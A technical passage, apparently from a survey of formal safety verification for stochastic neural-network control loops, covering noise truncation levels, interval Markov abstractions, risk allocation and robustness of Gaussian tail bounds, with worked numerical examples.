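The model keeps the shape of the noise because the adversary chooses only where the state lies within the current band, and the noise is then drawn from the Gaussian distribution. Under plain truncation, the adversary chooses the noise value itself. From the outer band, the next state lands in the inner band with a probability of at least 84 per cent, wherever in the outer band the adversary places the current state. Narrower bands leave the adversary less choice, so the bound approaches the true value as the grid becomes finer.

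*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) builds such models for neural networks with fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The networks describe how the machine moves, and one network can represent a plant and a neural controller together. The method first whitens the noise, so that the probability of landing in a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. Bound propagation then encloses all the noise-free next states from a cell in another box. The probability of landing in a target cell is highest when the noise-free next state is the point in this box closest to the target's centre, and lowest when it is the farthest point. Checking these two points gives the interval of transition probabilities without a separate optimisation for each pair of cells.

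In one test, a three-dimensional car model had to overtake an obstacle by switching between seven feedback controllers. The software started with a coarse grid and split the cells that caused the most uncertainty, mainly around the corners of the obstacle. It finished in about 36 minutes with roughly 10,000 cells, a fifth as many as in a uniform grid of the same final resolution. Other tests used networks with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons per layer.

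Noise that multiplies the state instead of being added to it may not give such simple formulas. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) handles it by dividing the noise into cells and computing which states the system can reach from each state cell under each noise cell. Under an unbounded outer noise cell, the system can reach many state cells, and the noise cell's tail mass counts towards the upper bound for each of them.

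In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) compute the intervals for linear systems from recorded noise samples, without knowing the noise distribution. All the intervals contain the true probabilities at a chosen confidence level, and more samples make them narrower. Some of the resulting models had hundreds of millions of transitions.

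The horizon doesn't affect the size of these models, only how many times the software repeats the update. But their size grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. A grid with 12 cells per coordinate has 20,736 cells and 430 million pairs of cells in four dimensions, and 3 million cells and 9 trillion pairs in six. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2024) first stabilises a linear system with a simple feedback controller, which cuts the size of the model's graph by up to 90 per cent. Even a cut of that size wouldn't offset the growth from one more coordinate, which multiplies the number of pairs on this grid by 144.

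## Choosing the truncation level

In plain truncation, the set analysis has to prove safety against every noise value inside the cutoff. The cutoff therefore can't be placed so far out that it hardly affects the result, as it can with certificates and Markov models. This means the choice of the truncation level k largely determines how tight the failure bound is.

Every k gives a sound bound if the analyst adds the tail mass and uses the correct noise model. If either condition fails, changing k cannot make the bound sound. Increasing k leaves less probability outside the regions but makes the set analysis looser, because more noise is included.

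### The largest level that still proves safety

With a pure set analysis and one-dimensional noise, the failure bound is T × 2(1 − Φ(k)) if the safety proof succeeds and 1 if it doesn't. The first value falls as k grows, so the best k is the largest one at which the proof still succeeds.

In the small loop, the computed half-width approaches 0.2k and must not exceed 0.6.

| k | Limit of the half-width | Failure bound over 20 steps |
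| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 | 91% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 24.8% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5.4% |
| 3.01 | 0.602 | none: the set overlaps the unsafe region at step 9 |

Bisection finds this point for any loop. It starts with one level at which the proof succeeds and one at which it fails, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the switch. From a starting range of 2 to 4, eight runs locate the switch to within 0.01. A finer search isn't worth the computing time, because near k = 3 raising k by 0.01 only lowers the bound from 5.4 to about 5.2 per cent.

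A proof at one level also covers every lower level, since the smaller regions lie inside the larger ones. However, some tools choose their relaxations by rules of thumb, so an analysis may occasionally fail at one level and succeed at a higher one. Bisection can then miss the best level k, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

The analyst can try many levels and keep the best without a statistical correction, because each successful run proves a bound on the same number. But if the tail masses come from recorded data, the confidence statement has to cover all the levels the analyst tried, or the analyst has to estimate the tail mass at the chosen level from fresh data.

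In *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018) instead fix the required probability of safety, α, and look for starting states from which some controller can achieve it over N steps. Each step's noise region must then have probability α^(1/N). They also use bisection, but to scale a polytope until it has this probability rather than to find the largest one the set analysis can handle.

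In the small loop, a requirement of 95 per cent over 20 steps gives k = 3.016, and the proof fails, but a requirement of 94 per cent gives k = 2.96, and the proof succeeds. An engineer who tests only the 95 per cent requirement gets no guarantee, while a search over k would have found a guarantee of 94.7 per cent for independent draws.

Gleason and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the failure probability. If the best possible control can't keep the machine safe even with the most favourable noise in some region, the failure probability is at least the probability that all the noise falls in that region. The gap between the two bounds limits how much a better choice of regions could gain.

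### How loose network bounds lower the usable level

Suppose the set analysis multiplies the half-width by g at each step before it adds the noise. After T steps the half-width is kσ(1 − gᵀ)/(1 − g), so in the small loop the largest usable level is

k = 6(1 − g)/(1 − g²⁰).

The true factor is 0.5. With linear bounds on the two ReLUs, the computed factor is 1 − α/2, where α is now the slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below. A small error in choosing this slope makes the computed bounds much looser.

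| Slope α | Growth factor g | Usable k | Failure bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 2.7 | 13.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 2.1 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | none below 100% |

An analysis that treats the plant and the network as separate intervals has g = 1.5. The largest usable k over 20 steps is less than 0.001, so almost all the noise lies outside the regions. This analysis is useful only over very short horizons. It gives a failure bound of 3.3 per cent for two steps, 62 per cent for three, and no useful bound for four.

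Bounding the controller separately from the machine can fail even when the machine is stable without its controller. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) gives an example with two states and a linear controller that speeds up the return to zero. The simplest method computes the range of the controller's output and allows any value in that range, regardless of the state. For every box around zero, some allowed values can push the state out, even without noise, so no positive k is usable.

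A better method computes the controller's output separately on each edge of the box. A third method tracks how the output depends on the state, which generally takes more computation. Suppose the box has half-widths 0.5 and 1, and a disturbance is added to the equation for the second state. Using the inequalities in the example, the state can be shown to stay in the box for disturbances of up to 3 with the edge method and up to 4 with the third method. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, k can therefore be as high as 3 with the edge method and 4 with the third. Raising k from 3 to 4 divides the tail mass by 43.

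### Methods that keep a distribution inside the set

The best k is much larger for methods such as ProbStar and Kousik's zonotents, which keep a probability density on the retained noise and so don't need a complete safety proof. For the small loop, the bound is 3.7 in a million from inside the regions plus the tail masses.

| k | Inside the regions | Tail over 20 steps | Total failure bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
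| 3 | 0.0000037 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.0000037 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 0.0000037 | 0.000011 | 0.000015 |
| 6 | 0.0000037 | 0.00000004 | 0.000004 |

At k = 6 the tail makes up about 1 per cent of the total, so a larger k would gain almost nothing.

With a real network, computing time limits how large k can be, because a wider noise region gives the ReLUs wider input ranges. On an input range from −r to r, the chord that bounds a ReLU from above is r/2 too high at zero. Doubling k doubles this error. Splitting the range at zero removes the error, but the number of pieces can grow quickly.

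Suppose a network has five inputs and one hidden layer, and 30 of its ReLUs can switch on or off within the region at k = 3. Their switching planes can cut the five-dimensional input space into as many as 174,437 pieces. If 60 ReLUs can switch within the region at k = 6, the maximum rises to about 6.0 million. Most of the new pieces lie far from the mean and have very little probability, so a method that spends equal time on every piece wastes most of its time on them.

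The hull method of Li and colleagues avoids this waste by splitting the most probable boxes first, so a larger initial region adds little computation. Its stopping rule gives a way to choose k. The algorithm stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a threshold ε, but the tail outside the initial region isn't in any box, so the final gap between the upper and lower bounds can be as large as ε plus the tail mass. For five independent inputs and ε = 0.001, k = 4.27 keeps the tail mass to a tenth of ε. At k = 3 it would be 13 times ε, and further splitting would not reduce it.

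### Unequal levels across steps and coordinates

Using the same k for every coordinate and step is simple but often makes the failure bound larger than necessary. Suppose four copies of the small loop run side by side, and the first becomes unsafe at 0.6 while the other three become unsafe at 1.0. With k = 3 for all four, the failure bound is 21.6 per cent. The other three loops remain safe at k = 5, where their 60 tail masses add up to 0.003 per cent, so using k = 5 for them lowers the total bound to 5.4 per cent.

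Researchers in motion planning call this idea risk allocation. They look for a plan that has a low objective value and keeps the total probability of violating any constraint within a budget. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces the practice of giving each constraint a share of the budget to Prékopa (1999). In *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2008), Ono and Williams first proposed optimising the shares and tested the idea on depth planning for an underwater vehicle.

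Later that year Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, gave a fast algorithm for linear systems with Gaussian noise. It starts with equal shares and computes the best plan. Constraints are active if the plan reaches their safety margins. The algorithm cuts the shares of the inactive constraints towards the probability that the current plan violates them. It then divides the freed budget among the active constraints, which shrinks their margins, and plans again. The old plan is still allowed, so the objective value never gets worse.

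The team compared methods on 237 random problems with a failure budget of 5 per cent.

| Method | Average cost of the plan | Failure rate in simulation | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 3.8% | 0.33 seconds |
| Older method based on ellipsoids | 0.350 | below 0.001% | 0.05 seconds |
| Optimisation over sampled trajectories | 0.096 | 2.8% | 212 seconds |

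The ellipsoid method used almost none of the permitted risk, and its plans had objective values nearly four times as high. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal and optimised shares of a 3 per cent risk budget. The true failure probability was far below the budget with equal shares and close to it with iterative allocation.

Some risk can be saved without optimising how it is allocated. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) considers planners that can switch constraints off. A switched-off constraint holds for every value of the random quantities, so its share of the risk can be zero. *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* combines risk allocation with the Cantelli inequality, for noise with a known mean and variance but an unknown distribution.

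These planners divide the budget among constraints on the state, but the same principle applies when truncation divides it among draws of noise. Suppose that a disturbance of one standard deviation at step t can move the critical quantity by cₜ, and that the total movement must not exceed R. The analyst chooses the truncation levels kₜ to minimise the sum of the tail masses 2(1 − Φ(kₜ)) subject to Σ cₜkₜ ≤ R. Raising kₜ lowers the tail mass at a rate of 2φ(kₜ), where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and uses up the allowance R at a rate of cₜ. At the optimum the ratio of these rates is the same for every step, so φ(kₜ) is proportional to cₜ. An analysis that carries linear bounds in all the disturbances through the horizon also provides estimates of the cₜ.

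The gain depends on when the machine is at risk. Suppose the small loop only has to be within 0.6 of zero at step 20, like a spacecraft that has to be aligned when it docks. A draw's influence halves with each later step, so the best levels are 2.78 for the last draw, 3.02 for the one before and 3.24 for the one before that. Seven draws from the end, the level passes 4. These levels reduce the failure bound from 5.4 to 1.04 per cent.

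If the limit applies at every step, as it does in the original loop, unequal levels help much less. The first four draws can have levels of 3.66, 3.47, 3.26 and 3.04, because the loop starts at zero and the computed set does not yet fill the safe interval. After that it does, and each level has to be 3. The bound falls only to 4.7 per cent.

### Nested regions

Large draws are rare, and two in one run are much rarer, so the analysis can use a second, wider region for a single large draw. In the small loop, suppose one draw at an unknown step can reach 3.3 standard deviations while the other nineteen stay within 2.7. The ordinary draws keep the state below 0.54, and the large one adds at most 0.06, so the state never exceeds 0.6.

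A run can now fail only if some draw exceeds 3.3 standard deviations or at least two draws exceed 2.7. A draw exceeds 3.3 standard deviations with probability 0.00097 and 2.7 with probability 0.00693, and there are 190 pairs of steps. Hence

P(F) ≤ 20 × 0.00097 + 190 × 0.00693² = 0.0193 + 0.0091, or about 2.8 per cent.

This is roughly half of the 5.4 per cent from a single level, and no other pair of levels does noticeably better.

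In general, if set analyses prove safety for several regions of noise sequences, a run can fail only if its noise lies outside all of them. Here there are twenty such regions, one for each step at which the large draw may occur. The analyst can run the analysis twenty times, or run it once with two sets, one containing the states possible before any large draw and the other containing the states possible after one.

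Gleason and colleagues (2018) instead calculate a set of safe starting states for each of several noise regions with the same probability, then take the union of these sets. *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods* (2017) had calculated the set for only one region. The union is still valid because each starting state needs a proof for only one region. For linear systems with convex safe sets and suitable noise, they can also fill in the gaps between the sets.

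The two-level bound needs more information about the noise than plain truncation does, because the term 190 × 0.00693² assumes that the draws are independent. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability of at least two draws beyond 2.7 may be as high as half the expected number of such draws, or 6.9 per cent. The total is then 8.9 per cent, which is worse than the single-level bound.

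More levels would lower the bound further for independent draws. In the extreme case, the region would contain exactly the noise sequences that keep the loop safe, and the probability outside it would be the true failure probability, but finding that region for a neural network would require solving the original problem.

### How far to trust the tail

At k = 6, the tail mass is about two in a billion per draw. This figure is correct only if the noise is exactly Gaussian, even at values far beyond any that most machines ever record. The next table shows the probability of exceeding the same fixed limits under two other assumptions. In the first, the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than assumed. In the second, the standard deviation is correct, but the noise follows a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

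| Assumed k | Gaussian as assumed | Standard deviation 10% larger | Student's t, same standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The error in the standard deviation multiplies the tail mass by 2.4 at k = 3 and by 25 at k = 6. The heavier tails multiply it by 4 at k = 3 and by about 290,000 at k = 6. With the heavier tails, the tail term at k = 6 over twenty steps would be 1.1 per cent instead of 0.000004 per cent.

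Moving the cutoff further out doesn't protect against a wrong covariance, because errors in the model also affect the part of the bound that comes from inside the regions. With a standard deviation of 0.11 in the small loop, this part rises from 3.7 to 42 in a million, while the tail at k = 6 adds only one in a million.

A few thousand recorded draws would be enough to detect a t-distribution this heavy, but not necessarily a rarer problem. Suppose one draw in a million comes from a gust with ten times the usual standard deviation. A record of 100,000 draws has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such gust. But the gusts alone exceed six ordinary standard deviations with a probability of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per draw, about 280 times the nominal tail mass. Confirming the nominal tail mass from data alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take at least 1.5 billion draws with none beyond the limit,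 or about six months of recording at 100 draws per second.

An analyst can include this doubt in the bound. Suppose the true distribution of each draw, given everything that happened before it, is within total variation distance η of the Gaussian. The failure probability is then at most the computed bound plus Tη. For the gusts, η is at most one in a million, which adds 20 in a million over twenty steps. For a method that keeps the density, the total is 35 in a million at k = 5 and 24 in a million at k = 6. No larger k can bring it below 20 in a million, so there is little point in lowering the tail mass far below η.

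The weaker assumption that the noise is sub-Gaussian also helps. The tail mass is then at most 2 exp(−k²/2), which is 8 times the Gaussian value at k = 3 and 15 times at k = 6. According to *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, sub-Gaussian noise includes all bounded distributions, and the distribution can change from step to step. Student's t is not sub-Gaussian, and the analyst still needs a valid upper bound on the variance parameter.

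Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, let the probabilities themselves be uncertain. They warn that settling on one precise distribution can create false confidence. Their method divides each input into intervals and sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each. In the small loop, an analyst might state only that noise beyond 0.3 has a probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent per draw, which would make the truncation bound 20 per cent.

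The method treats dependence between inputs in the same way. It needs only a lower and an upper limit on the copula, the function that combines the distributions of single variables into a joint distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues show how to pass these limits through a network's weighted sums and activation functions. The resulting bounds on the probability of a safe output hold for every distribution that fits the stated limits. The method covers single networks, not control loops.

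### Weighing several levels at once

A controller that plans with reachable sets can use several probability levels at once. Cao and Coogan compute nested reachable sets at four levels, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, for their car on a road with unknown friction. The planner minimises an objective that includes the area of overlap between each set and the obstacle, multiplied by the set's probability level. A position inside all four sets therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one only in the outermost set. The planner rewards overlap with the goal in the same way.

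In 1,000 simulated runs, this plan reached the goal 651 times and never hit the obstacle. The cautious plan, based on the full range of friction, also avoided the obstacle but reached the goal only 580 times. Using four levels took 527 seconds to compute, compared with 162 for the cautious plan.

The weights express a preference but don't limit the probability of a collision. The planner may allow some overlap with the obstacle if the reward is large enough, so a guarantee still requires a single level whose sets avoid the obstacle. Cao and Coogan also give a shortcut for levels between two they have already computed. They widen the inner set in proportion to the added probability, using known limits on how fast the system and the disturbance bounds can change, but never beyond the outer set. A search for the best level could use this shortcut to avoid some full runs.

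Another option is to drop the worst case altogether and estimate the probability of success from simulations. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, train a neural network to do this. Their first example is the system

x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) + 0.01(u(t) + w(t)),

where the command u is at most 1 in size and the noise is a standard Gaussian truncated at four standard deviations. The state has to reach the interval from −2 to −1 from above.

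Worst-case analysis fails at any reasonable truncation level. If k is at least 2, an adversary can choose noise of size 2, which always cancels the command and keeps the state above −1. If k is below 2, the tail mass is at least 4.6 per cent per step, which adds up to more than 1 over the dozens of steps the journey usually takes. With random noise, however, the trained network finds many starting states from which success is very likely.

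Its estimates depend on the noise used in training and are not bounds. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward six metres without falling. It switched to a more cautious controller whenever its estimated probability of success dropped below 99 per cent. At the noise level used in training, it succeeded in 97.2 per cent of runs. When Fontanari and colleagues raised the noise by a third, it succeeded in 91.0 per cent, falling about three times as often.
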